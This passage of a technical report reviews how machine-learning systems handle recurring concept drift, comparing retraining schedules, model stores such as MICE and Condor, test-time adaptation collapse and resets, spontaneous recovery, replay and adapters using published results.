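| No retraining | 48.9 | 50.1 | 52.5 |

The schedule was clearly best when the concept changed once, whether abruptly or gradually. Under recurring drift, however, the error trigger finished 4.1 points ahead of the schedule. That lead had a p-value of 0.14 after correction for the number of comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Both methods also did poorly, given that guessing would get about half the answers right.

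The design may have put the schedule at a disadvantage. The system retrains every 1,000 cases with a budget of 10 and every 2,000 with a budget of 5. If the count starts at the beginning of the stream, every retraining falls exactly on a switch, so each new model learns the concept that has just ended. A schedule shifted by a few hundred cases might have done much better.

When deployment was fast, the error trigger used up its whole budget on random rises in the error rate before the midpoint. Slow deployment happened to make it retrain less often, and its accuracy after a single abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%. A team that relies on an error trigger should therefore set a minimum interval between retrainings or reserve part of the budget for later.

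None of these policies saved past models for reuse. The system trained every new model on recent data, although only two concepts alternated and two saved models would have covered the whole second half of the stream. Reuse would also have shortened the delay. At the slowest setting in the main experiments, training took 500 cases and deployment another 20, so a model that began training halfway through a 1,000-case period went live 20 cases after its concept had ended. A saved model would have needed only the 20 cases for deployment. The study is therefore evidence about when to retrain, but not about whether reusing saved models would have been better.

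In the other set of runs, the model also updated slightly after every labelled case, and the retraining policy then hardly mattered. Averaged over the three kinds of drift, all four policies scored between 77.1% and 77.4%, compared with 65.8% for the best policy with a frozen model. Across the artificial data and two real data sets, none of 54 comparisons between policies met Dasari's standard for a practically important difference, which included a gap of more than two percentage points. On loan data, never retraining scored 71.5% and scheduled retraining scored 70.2%. Dasari attributes the gap to full retraining on a small recent sample, which briefly discarded what the model had learned.

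This is a strong result for continuous updating, but it comes from a linear model that can relearn quickly and always has fresh labels. Dasari did not test label delay. A fraud filter that receives its labels a month late can't make these updates in time, whatever its retraining policy.

Continuous updating has a further advantage when a concept changes steadily instead of abruptly. In such a stream, no concept lasts long enough for a system to store it. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) includes an experiment in which the boundary between two classes rotated at a constant rate. The learner's error fell during the drift because its estimate was catching up with the boundary.

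### How MICE combines its store with recent data

MICE, short for Mixture of In-Context Experts, is the system that Wu and colleagues built around a fixed tabular foundation model. An expert here is that model combined with one particular set of labelled rows. For each batch of 100 cases, MICE goes through these steps:

1. When the labels of the previous batch arrive, it adds the new rows to three sliding windows, which hold the last 100, 300 and 1,000 rows.
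2. It checks whether the error rate has risen sharply. If so, it ends the current segment of the stream at the most likely point of change. If not, it ends the segment after 500 rows.
3. It compares the finished segment with the stored contexts. If the best of them causes at most two percentage points of extra error on the segment, MICE merges the two. Otherwise it stores the segment as a new context.
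4. It makes predictions with every window and every stored context, and gives most weight to those that did best on the last labelled batch.
5. It mixes this combined prediction with that of the 1,000-row window, according to how well each has done over roughly the last ten batches.

The test in step 2 compares up to three recent batches with up to five earlier ones. It reports a change if the error rate has risen by more than

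√(½ × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) × ln 1000),

where n₁ is the number of earlier rows and n₂ the number of recent ones. With 500 earlier rows and one recent batch of 100, the rise must exceed 20 percentage points. With three recent batches, it must exceed about 14. A smaller change will normally go unnoticed, so rows from before and after it can end up in the same segment. MICE also leaves segments of fewer than 300 rows out of the store, so it would not keep a separate context for a campaign of 200 messages.

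In step 4, each expert's weight is proportional to e^(−10 × log-loss). Suppose campaign A has returned and the stored spring context has a log-loss of 0.2 on the last batch, while a window full of summer mail has 0.7. The difference of 0.5 gives the spring context about 148 times (e⁵) the window's weight. If the difference were only 0.01, the weights would be 52% and 48%. Differences that small are typical of real streams, so step 4 alone would change the weights in response to noise.

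Step 5 limits how much worse MICE can do than the window. It scores each of the two predictions by half the Brier score, which is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. MICE adds up these scores over time, multiplying the previous total by 0.9 at each batch, and shifts weight to the prediction with the lower total. Wu and colleagues prove that MICE's total cannot exceed the window's by more than 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, whatever the stream contains.

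That guarantee is looser than it may appear. With a discount of 0.9, the total covers the equivalent of ten batches, so the bound allows an extra loss of about 0.14 per batch. The window's average loss on the real streams was 0.116, so MICE could more than double it without breaking the guarantee. The largest total excess on 33 development streams was 0.15, about a ninth of the limit. The guarantee applies to the Brier score, not to accuracy.

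### Results on controlled streams

Wu and colleagues tested MICE on 24 controlled streams, in which three concepts alternated and gave contradictory labels to many of the same inputs. They also used 30 streams from standard artificial generators, 29 real streams, and nine further segments of real data that had not been used to develop any method. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent. The reset system empties its context when the drift detector DDM raises an alarm. Adaptive Random Forest is one of ten trained models in the comparison.

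| System | Controlled | Generators | Real | Unseen real segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 86.4 | 95.0 | 83.8 | 98.59 |
| Reset after an alarm | 84.1 | 94.8 | 81.5 | 98.49 |
| Three windows, no store | 81.6 | 94.6 | 83.0 | 98.44 |
| 1,000-row window | 61.9 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 98.57 |
| Adaptive Random Forest | 67.7 | 88.0 | 73.4 | 98.39 |

On the controlled streams, MICE beat the 1,000-row window by 24.5 points, mostly because the window did badly. A system that forgets at the right moment, without a store, gains 22 of those points, and the store adds the remaining 2.3. Comparing a store only with a long sliding window therefore greatly overestimates the store's value.

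The trained models did worse than the reset system on the controlled streams, even though they learned continuously. This seems to contradict Dasari's result, but the tasks were different. Some of the controlled concepts take the foundation model more than 1,000 rows to learn, and a trained tree ensemble starts without any pre-training. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the response to drift. On the real streams, the foundation model with a plain window and no store beat Adaptive Random Forest by about ten points.

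How much the store helped depended on where its segments began and ended. In a test described earlier, segments that mixed two concepts turned a gain of three points over the reset system into a loss of nearly four. Before running a second test, Wu and colleagues predicted that fixed 500-row segments would beat the reset system on at least 10 of 12 streams with misaligned changes, by an average of at least one point. The segments beat it on eight, and the average gain was 0.47 points.

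Cutting the stream at detected changes largely solved this. MICE beat the reset system on 70 of 72 new streams whose changes came at random positions, by an average of 2.85 points. When each visit lasted 500 rows, the gain was 5.2 points with detected boundaries and 0.7 with fixed segments. When each visit lasted 2,000 rows, the gains were 1.5 and 0.7 points, respectively. MICE with detected boundaries was also ahead on all of another 72 streams.

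The detector found 570 of the 576 changes in the first group of streams, each in the batch where it happened or the next one. Even so, in 12% of the segments, more than 5% of the rows came from another concept. The changes were easy to find because the concepts in such streams disagree on at least half of the inputs on average. For a fraud scheme that affects 1% of payments, the same test would almost never detect a change, and MICE would go back to cutting segments every 500 rows.

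### Results on real streams

On the 29 real streams, MICE averaged 83.8% accuracy and the 1,000-row window averaged 83.3%. MICE was ahead on 24 streams and never fell more than 0.23 points behind. In an ablation with fixed segments, removing the stored contexts lowered accuracy on 28 streams, by an average of 0.35 points. The stored contexts therefore help on real data, but they prevent only three or four errors per thousand cases.

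Step 5 matters more here than on the controlled streams. Without it, the fixed-segment version matched the window's 83.3% overall but fell up to 2.3 points behind on individual streams. On the controlled streams, the same version did slightly better without step 5, at 86.8% compared with 86.4%. Step 5 slightly slows the return to an old context, but it is worth including when the operator doesn't know whether conditions recur.

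The reset system was second-best on the controlled streams, but on real streams it trailed the plain window by 1.8 points, and by up to 9.6 points on one of them. Emptying the memory helps when old rows contradict the new concept, but it discards rows that still apply if the alarm is false or only a small part of the concept has changed.

MICE's largest gain over the 1,000-row window was 4.7 points, on Rialto, a stream that follows a daily cycle. Rialto is the clearest real example of what a store of past models is meant to handle, because its conditions return often and regularly. The next largest gains, up to 1.9 points, came on insect-sensor streams.

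A longer window was often a better use of computing time. When Wu and colleagues gave the foundation model the last 3,000 rows, it took 0.42 seconds per batch, compared with 1.07 for MICE, and was more accurate than the fixed-segment version of MICE on 21 of the 29 streams. MICE still had the higher average accuracy, by 0.31 points, because it was ahead by 6.9 points on Rialto and by 3.3 to 5.5 points on four of the insect streams. These figures imply that the longer window was ahead by an average of about 0.6 points on the other 24 streams.

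On Rialto, MICE's lead was larger over the 3,000-row window than over the 1,000-row one, so tripling the window's length seems to have lowered accuracy by about two points, presumably because the longer window mixed more of the day's conditions. An engineer can quickly compare window lengths like this before building a store. If accuracy improves as the window grows, old data are still useful without sorting. If it falls, the old rows conflict with the present concept, and separating them by concept may help.

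The results on the 29 streams warrant caution because the streams come from only 13 sources, seven of the streams are about insects, and Wu and colleagues used many of them while developing MICE. The fairest test is the nine unseen segments, which contain ransomware payments and network intrusions. On these, MICE scored 98.59% and the plain window scored 98.57%. The researchers had predicted that MICE would be the most accurate of the foundation-model systems on at least six of the nine segments, but it was the most accurate on four.

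### Condor on email and spam

An older method did much better on two streams of messages. Condor, which Zhao, Cai and Zhou (2018), in *Handling Concept Drift via Model Reuse*, introduced, uses old models both to make predictions and to train new ones. It builds a new linear model when ADWIN detects drift, or after 50 cases if it detects none. The new model's coefficients, w, minimise

average loss on the new cases + μ × (squared distance between w and w_p),

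where w_p is a weighted average of the old models' coefficients and μ sets how strongly the new model should resemble them. When few new cases are available, the second term keeps the new model close to the old ones. Condor starts by giving all its models equal weight and lowers a model's weight after each case according to its loss, so models that fit the current concept soon dominate.

The email stream contains 1,500 newsgroup posts, which a simulated reader labels as interesting or not. The reader's interests alternate every 300 posts, between only medicine and only space and baseball. The spam stream contains 9,324 real messages. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

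| Method | Email | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Condor | 95.6 | 95.4 |
| Better of two sliding windows | 74.7 | 91.9 |
| Dynamic Weighted Majority, an ensemble | 78.2 | 91.9 |
| DTEL, which adapts stored trees | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| ADACC, designed for recurring concepts | 77.5 | 94.9 |

Condor's lead over the windows was 21 points on email but only 3.5 on spam. The email stream suits model reuse unusually well because it has only two concepts, and every label is reversed between them. In a demonstration with one model per period, four labelled posts were enough to shift 83% of the weight to the two models that fitted the fifth period. The spam messages come with no such schedule of when changes occur.

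Zhao and colleagues took the figures for ADACC from the paper that introduced it, so the conditions may have differed. In another of their experiments, averaged over ten trials, Condor itself scored 91.6% on email. Condor also keeps only the newest 25 models and adds one at least every 50 cases, so its models never go back more than 1,250 cases. If a spam campaign returned after 5,000 messages, Condor would have no models left from its earlier appearance.

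The 2026 evidence on spam is weaker still. Wu and colleagues' spam stream had only 61 batches, too few to rule out that MICE was meaningfully worse than a plain window.

### Why large gains shrink on real data

In an artificial stream, the experimenter guarantees that old concepts return, but nobody knows how often, if ever, they return in most real benchmarks. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes the extreme case of data sets that count as streams only because they are long, and whose examples could have come in any order. If each example is equally likely at any time, there is no drift, so neither forgetting old data nor sorting it by concept can help. PokerHand, a list of poker hands, is one of these data sets, yet researchers regularly use it to test methods for drift. It supplied several of the segments in the MICE experiments.

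Real inputs can also change without affecting the task. Dasari screened five real data sets and rejected three, including a set of card payments in which 190 of 428 inputs had a significantly different distribution in the second half but the classifier's accuracy did not consistently fall. ADWIN still used its entire retraining budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations, because fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated widely. Dasari rejected the other two sets because one covered too short a period for repeated tests and the other was so easy that every policy would have scored nearly 100%.

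Even when a concept returns, reusing a stored model may gain little if the system can relearn the concept quickly, as on the generator streams. A better matching procedure can't recover accuracy that relearning has already restored. Halstead and colleagues found that SELeCT chose stored models about as well as a theoretically optimal selector, yet its kappa was at most 0.15 higher than that of existing methods. ECPF also came second on real data to a forest that stores no past models.

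Methods with short memory can score well on some benchmarks for reasons unrelated to drift. The best-known of these benchmarks is Electricity, which records every half hour whether the price of power in New South Wales is going up or down. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a predictor that only repeats the last label. The price goes down 58% of the time, so if the labels were independent, this predictor would be right 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It was right 85.3% of the time because rises and falls come in long runs.

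To show how this misleads, Žliobaitė considered a predictor that raises drift alarms at random and always predicts the most common label since the last alarm. With no alarms, its accuracy is 58%. Accuracy rises as alarms become more frequent, reaching 85.3% when the predictor repeats the last label every time. The alarms detect nothing, but an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the drift detection was working. Similarly, a system that switched arbitrarily among stored models could appear to recognise old concepts.

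Only two of the twelve classifiers that Žliobaitė ran on Electricity beat this simple predictor, and 11 of 17 published results fell below it. Condor's 84.7%, reported five years later, was the highest score among the six methods in that comparison but is also slightly below the simple predictor's.

Researchers still use the Electricity data set. *AIBL* (2026), a paper on a classifier that predicts from remembered cases, includes a test on it but sensibly gives no recovery times, because nobody has marked when its concepts change. An evaluator should also report the score of the last-label predictor, using only labels that would have arrived by the time of each prediction. In the MICE experiments, labels came one batch of 100 cases late, so on Electricity the latest known label would have been half an hour old for the first case in a batch and about two days old for the last.

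### Which response fits which conditions

The table below assumes that the team has scored old models on later periods and measured how quickly its model relearns. If several rows apply, the row on label delay takes priority because most of the other responses depend on timely labels.

| Deployment conditions | Response the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Labels arrive much later than the conditions change | Choose a stored model by calendar or by a measured cause, and confirm with a few quickly labelled cases | Weak: Dasari tested no delay, and Wu and colleagues tested only one batch |
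| Labels arrive at once and a few hundred cases suffice for relearning | Continuous updates, or a reset for a foundation model; no store | Good for linear models and artificial streams |
| The concept moves steadily and never settles | Continuous updates | Moderate: mainly artificial streams |
| The model stays frozen between releases and changes are one-off | Scheduled retraining, at intervals longer than the deployment delay | Good for linear models |
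| The model stays frozen, conditions alternate and a store is impossible | An error trigger with a minimum interval, or a schedule shifted away from the switches | Weak: the trigger's lead was not significant |
| Old concepts clearly return and relearning takes more than 1,000 cases | A store, with segments cut at detected changes | Strong on controlled streams, little tested elsewhere |
| Conditions repeat in short, regular cycles and a longer window lowers accuracy | A store combined with short windows | Moderate: Rialto and the insect streams |
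| Nobody knows whether conditions return | A longer window first; add a store only if it beats that window on the team's own data | Moderate: the longer window won on 21 of 29 real streams |
| The order of cases carries no information | Train on all the data | Follows from the absence of drift |

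## Adapting one neural network while conditions repeat

A store of past models keeps what a system has learned about each condition separate. A single neural network can instead keep learning through every change, with its weights as the only record of the past. It needs no step for matching current conditions to a stored model and no rule for deleting old models. Its usefulness when a condition returns depends on how much of what it learned about that condition remains in the weights after training on others.

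### What forgetting leaves behind

When catastrophic forgetting lowers a network's accuracy on an old task, the weights may still contain most of the old solution in a form that no longer affects the output. If so, relearning the task takes fewer examples than learning it did the first time. Psychologists have known of this effect in people since the 19th century, and researchers found it in neural networks in the 1980s.

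Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separate the two kinds of loss. They trained a language model on facts about invented people, such as their home towns. Half of the people had home towns from one list and half from another. They then trained the model only on new people whose home towns came from the second list. Accuracy on the original people with towns from the first list collapsed almost at once, partly recovered although those people never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly.

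All the questions have similar wording, so the model represents them in similar ways, and the first updates push every representation in the same direction, towards the second list. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the output now favours the wrong towns. A normalisation layer fixes the total size of each representation, so a large shared shift limits how much of it can be specific to one person. Once the model has learned the new people individually, further training therefore reverses the shift, and the old facts reappear. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts build up and do not reverse.

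Subtracting the common shift from the outputs eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline. In OLMo 2 1B, a model pre-trained on real text, removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the hidden facts but lowered accuracy on the new ones. Without this intervention, the old facts came back only when the new ones were arbitrary. They stayed hidden when the model learned about real products, whose type hints at their maker. Most business data contain such regularities, so operators cannot count on forgotten knowledge coming back by itself.

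*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) makes a similar distinction with a network represented as a list of stored pairs. After the network learns to classify handwritten digits and then clothing, it performs badly on digits, even though all the pairs from the digits are still in the model.

A network retrained on an earlier task can perform worse than it did after first learning it. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), training on a first task reduced its loss to 0.092. Training on a conflicting task then raised that loss to 0.343, and retraining on the first task for the same length of time lowered it only to 0.119.

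An engineer can measure the effect by giving the same few labelled cases from campaign A to two networks, the live one and a copy saved before it saw A. If the live network learns faster, the earlier estimate of the gain from a store is too high, because it was based on a slower learning curve. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) proposes a test for damage from repeated returns. The experimenter trains a network on a new pattern for some of its inputs, retrains it on the original pattern for them, and repeats this many times. The error on the remaining inputs, whose correct answers never change, shows how much damage each cycle has done.

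### Adapting without labels

Relearning needs correct answers, which often arrive too late. Test-time adaptation avoids the wait by updating a model on unlabelled inputs. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) studied what happens when the same conditions keep returning, as they do for a surveillance camera whose lighting repeats every day.

The methods they examined most closely use two copies of the network. The teacher classifies the new images, and its answers, known as pseudo-labels, serve as if they were correct. The student trains on them. The teacher then moves a small way towards the student:

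new teacher = (1 − α) × old teacher + α × student.

When α is 0.001, the teacher takes on a thousandth of the difference at each step. This averaging keeps one bad batch from changing the teacher much, but it can't remove an error that has the same direction in every batch.

Hoang and colleagues assume that P(y|x) never changes; for example, a blurred photograph of a deer still shows a deer. In this report's terms, they study recurring virtual drift. Their methods could not handle the return of campaign A, because the summer filter would label the fake invoices as genuine, and training on those labels would increase its confidence in the wrong rule.

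For the main experiment, they used standard image sets with severe artificial corruptions, such as noise, and ran each method through the whole sequence of corruptions 20 times. Images of the same class tended to arrive together. The table gives the error in per cent on CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, and ImageNet-C, which has a thousand. RoTTA, TRIBE and ROID are existing adaptation methods, RDumb regularly resets the network to its original weights, and PeTTA is the researchers' own method.

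| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| ROID | 72.7 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

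RoTTA nearly halved the error on its first pass through CIFAR-10-C, but from the seventh visit onwards it did worse than a network that had never adapted, on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C its error first fell from 68.3% to 61.8% at the third visit, so a test that ended there would have suggested that repetition helps. TRIBE ended at the error rate of random guessing on ImageNet-C. On CIFAR-10-C it was the best method in the table, and the risk of collapse became clear only in a longer run of 40 visits.

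A collapsed network assigns all inputs to a few classes. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA eventually classified almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. The merged classes tended to be ones the original network already represented similarly, so a team can guess beforehand which classes are most at risk.

The decline depends on the method and the data. An earlier study, *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* (2022), repeated a cycle of paintings, clip art and sketches. Of the methods tested, TENT quickly deteriorated, while CoTTA kept improving. On CIFAR-10-C, where similar images came in runs, CoTTA misclassified more than 80% of images from the first visit onward. Both studies reused the same images at every visit, which rarely happens in deployment. *IMSE* (2026) used a different set of 5,000 images per corruption in each of ten rounds,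 and its method, which retrieves stored settings, reportedly stayed accurate throughout.

### How wrong labels feed on themselves

Hoang and colleagues explain collapse by analysing a simple classifier. To apply it to the spam filter, suppose each message has a single score. Genuine mail averages 0 and spam averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and half of all mail is spam. The filter keeps an estimated centre for each class and gives each message the more likely label. After each batch, it moves each class's centre 5% of the way towards the average score of the messages that just received that label.

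Let ε be the share of messages labelled genuine that are really spam. (The paper calls this the false negative rate, a term that usually means the share of spam that the filter misses.) If those mistakes are typical spam, the messages labelled genuine have an average score of (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 2 = 2ε. The centre for genuine mail, m, therefore moves towards spam whenever 2ε is greater than m. The general condition in the paper is

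ε > 1 − d / |μ₀ − μ₁|,

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the true centres and d is the distance from the estimated centre of genuine mail to the true centre of spam. Here d is 2 − m and the true centres are 2 apart, which again gives ε > m/2.

If ε, the share of spam among messages labelled genuine, stayed at 10%, the genuine centre would move from 0 to 0.2 and stop, and the filter would be only slightly worse, but ε rises as the centre moves. Moving the centre to 0.2 moves the boundary between the classes from 1.0 to 1.1, if the spam centre stays where it is. The share of spam below the boundary then rises from about 16% to 18%, so more spam is labelled genuine and the centre moves further. The process ends when the filter labels every message genuine, with ε at 50% and the centre at 1, the average of all mail. The filter can't recover, because no message is labelled spam and so the spam class gets no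 new data.

In the simulation, the researchers triggered the collapse by reversing 10% of the correct spam labels at random. Without these reversals, the same classifier remained stable, even though it mislabelled some messages near the boundary. Collapse therefore required an additional, lasting source of error in one direction, such as a severe change in the inputs or long runs of one class. It happens faster when α is large.

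PeTTA, short for persistent test-time adaptation, tries to stop the process early. It measures how far the network's internal representation of each class has moved from the original and expresses this as a number γ between 0 and 1. As γ rises, PeTTA updates the teacher more slowly and pulls the weights harder towards their original values:

α = (1 − γ) × α₀ and λ = γ × λ₀,

where λ is the strength of the pull, and α₀ and λ₀ are the maximum settings. At γ = 0.2, the teacher moves at 80% of full speed with a fifth of the maximum pull. At γ = 0.9, it moves at 10% with nine-tenths of the pull. A further penalty, the anchor loss, discourages predictions that differ from those of the original network.

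On ImageNet-C, the average error over 20 visits was 93.4% without the pull or the anchor loss, and 92.9% with a pull of fixed strength. The anchor loss alone reduced it to 68.1%, and the complete method to 60.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from staying close to the original network's answers, so PeTTA is only as safe as that network. The method also needs a sample of data similar to the network's original training data, and Hoang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

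### Resetting to the original weights

*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) proposed a much simpler safeguard, which resets the network to its original weights at fixed intervals. Changes to the weights can't accumulate for longer than one interval, but the network also loses whatever it has learned about conditions that will return. In the table above, RDumb never collapsed, but it did no better on its twentieth visit than on its first.

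Hoang and colleagues describe their version of RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) gives the usual interval as 1,000 steps, which would be 64,000 images at 64 images a step. If both descriptions are accurate, the earlier comparison gave RDumb very little time to adapt between resets.

Lim and colleagues retested resetting and PeTTA alongside their own method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR). ASR measures how strongly the average prediction in a batch concentrates on a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, ASR resets part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels begins. It resets more layers when the excess is larger. It then pulls back the weights that mattered most under earlier conditions towards their past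 averages.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns come from a cycle of four very difficult corruptions repeated 20 times. The last column comes from the hardest level of CCC, a long stream from Press and colleagues in which corruptions fade into one another. ReservoirTTA (2025) keeps several models specialised in different conditions.

| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 20 | CCC, hardest level |
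|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3.1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| PeTTA | 11.9 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 12.5 |
| ROID with regular resets | 35.6 | 35.8 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 31.5 | 37.1 | 13.7 |
| ROID with ASR | 35.7 | 43.0 | 22.2 |

PeTTA was again stable, but it barely adapted, and every version of ROID in the table performed far better. The two studies' results conflict even on CCC, where Hoang and colleagues had measured an average error of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. The order of the images doesn't explain the conflict, because regular resets also beat PeTTA by 16 points when Lim and colleagues grouped images by class. The implementation or the underlying adaptation method may explain it. ASR's lead was reported by its own developers, who chose its settings on a small part of the hardest CCC data. A team should therefore test both kinds of safeguard on its own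 stream before choosing.

The effect of regular resets also depends on whether the corruptions vary in length. On one version of the hardest CCC stream, where every corruption lasted equally long, resets raised ROID's accuracy from 9.6% to 14.0%. When the corruptions lasted for random periods, resets lowered it slightly, from 16.5% to 16.0%.

ASR can mistake a real change for a collapse. For example, a filter correctly gives most messages the same label during a wave of spam. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset does little harm even then, because training on such a one-sided batch would bias the network. In one of their tests, additional false alarms improved accuracy. But that test used images in balanced classes, so it is weak evidence about a fraud filter during an attack.

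### Recovery before a document returns

Under some conditions, a network gets better at an old task before the task comes back. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on 100 news articles in a fixed order. The model took ten training steps on each article before moving to the next and went through the sequence five times.

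During the second pass, the loss on the first article rose as expected until about the 60th article. Then it began to fall, although the model had not seen the first article again. By the time the article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. The other articles showed the same pattern. When the researchers shuffled the order on every pass, the loss on each article kept rising until that article returned.

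They measure the effect with a recovery score:

(highest loss − loss just before the return) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training).

If the loss on an article is 1.0 after training, climbs to 3.0 and falls to 1.8 before the article returns, the score is 1.2/2.0, or 0.6.

Training on the article after a given one helped almost as much as training on the one before it, so the model had learned that neighbouring articles are similar, not which one comes next. Yang and colleagues reproduce the effect in a toy model. Each article has a position that changes slowly, and a fast variable, w, jumps to the position of whichever article is in training. Before each jump, the article's own position moves slightly towards w, which is still at the previous article. Over many passes, neighbours draw together and the positions form a ring. As w moves round the ring, it approaches the first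 article's position before training returns to that article, so the loss on it falls.

The effect grew with model size and was much weaker in a model with 160 million parameters than in one with 410 million. It also appeared in models without pre-training and in some image classifiers. Over the second to fifth passes, Pythia-1B's average loss on the article it was about to train on was 1.03 with a fixed order and 1.51 with a shuffled order.

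A deployed system could benefit only if its conditions return in the same order. The experiments also tested how well the network remembered particular articles, not how well it handled new articles of the same kind. Hiding up to 30% of the words or shifting the passage weakened the recovery but did not eliminate it. Those changes are smaller than the ones in an autumn campaign, which consists of entirely new messages.

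No other group seems to have published a direct test of the effect. Palit and colleagues also found recovery without any repeat of the old data, but their experiment had no repeating cycle, and they attribute the recovery to the reversal of a common shift. Their work makes spontaneous recovery more plausible in general, but it leaves open whether Yang and colleagues' result holds for real streams.

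### Repeated tasks and replayed data

Continual learning is the study of networks that learn one task after another. Its tests traditionally present each task once and then measure forgetting. *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) argues for tests in which earlier classes come back. It cites a benchmark of objects seen from changing angles, where even a little repetition helped, and more repetition brought accuracy close to that of a network trained on everything at once. *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023) and *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024) study the same setting.

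Repetition makes a forgetful method look better because the method trains on the same conditions again each time they return. Evaluators should therefore separately score the first cases after a condition returns, and vary how long the condition is absent.

If the stream doesn't repeat often enough, the operator can replay old data during training. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned six sets of 500 facts in turn. After the last set, it kept 19.3% of its original score on the first. When half of the training material for each new set came from earlier sets, it kept 84.8%. At first, replay slowed new learning. It lowered the model's score on the second set, for example, from 45.8% to 38.1%, but slightly raised its scores on the last three. Averaged over all six sets, the model's final score was 31.0% with replay and 12.6% without. A model trained on all the facts together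 scored 61.2%, so replay closed less than half of the gap.

Unlike those facts, the labels of spring and summer invoices contradict one another, so replay can preserve both rules only if the inputs indicate which one applies, for example by including the date or the sending server.

### Adapters, expert modules and agent memory

A team can also put a store inside the network by freezing most of the weights and giving each condition its own small set, called an adapter. One common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Training on campaign B then changes only B's adapter and leaves A's intact.

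Yoon (2026), in *Neural Subspace Reallocation*, built such a store around a frozen image classifier. The system handles each task in five steps:

1. It summarises the incoming data as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares this with the embeddings of past tasks.
2. If the task has returned, it loads that task's adapters, its output layer and a list of the parts of the network that were active. For a new but related task, it starts from a weighted average of similar adapters.
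3. It trains the adapters on the new data, with a penalty for departing from stored outputs of earlier tasks.
4. It compresses each adapter by keeping only the half of its directions that have the most effect.
5. It saves the result, which takes up about 0.29 MB per task.

Yoon tested the system on five sets of 20 image classes that repeated in a cycle, and counted the training batches it needed to regain 97% of its original accuracy. It needed an average of 1.27 batches with the store and 13.33 without it. Yoon counts 15 batches as a failure to recover elsewhere in the paper, so the version without a store was often close to failing, and the tenfold difference partly reflects the 15-batch limit.

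Yoon concludes that the store matters and that the rule for choosing active parts does not need to be learned. The second point is well supported. Copying the list of active parts from the most similar past task gave immediate recovery, while a controller trained by reinforcement learning needed 1.8 batches. But saved adapters help little if the system activates the wrong ones. With the same store, a rule that chose parts by the size of their training gradients needed 14 batches to recover, about as many as a system with no store.

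The paper also proves that the advantage of a store grows each time a task returns. T tasks repeated over M cycles give T(M − 1) returns, so five tasks over three cycles give ten chances to avoid relearning. The proof assumes that the system can always tell which task has returned, which is the hard part in practice. In another test, the version with the learned controller did not recover at all when a task returned after one or three others. The experiments all used small image tasks and three random seeds, and average accuracy was only about 44% even with the best rules.

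*Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Cygert and Masana, 2026) describes a system with even smaller stored settings, a list of 2,304 numbers for each condition. A fixed random formula expands each list into changes to 24,576 weights. When the activity of the network's first layer departs from its running average, the system saves the current list and searches its stored lists for a better starting point. This method needs no labels, but it can't detect a change in the labels alone.

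One stored entry can serve several similar conditions. *DPCore* (2024) stores prompts, which are small learned additions to the input, and uses a single prompt for three kinds of image noise, for example. It performed better than a system with a separate prompt for every condition, even though that system was given the starting point of each condition. Sharing a prompt across very different conditions made performance worse.

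Instead of switching discretely between expert modules, a gate sets how much each module contributes for each input, so two conditions can be active at once during a gradual change. The gate can also forget if training on new inputs changes how it directs old ones. *MINGLE* limits this by allowing only changes to the gate that leave its response to earlier tasks largely unaffected.

An agent built on a language model can keep its store outside the network, as written notes that a search program adds to the prompt, much as some tabular models use stored rows. An agent that handles invoices might note in spring that unknown senders are usually fraudsters, and in summer that they are usually genuine. A search for "unknown sender" in autumn would find both notes. If each note includes its date and the evidence that prompted it, the agent or its operator has some chance of choosing correctly between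 them. People can read, correct and delete notes far more easily than weights, but this also makes it easier for anyone who gains access to the file to read or change what the agent has stored.

### Choosing among resets, replay and adapters

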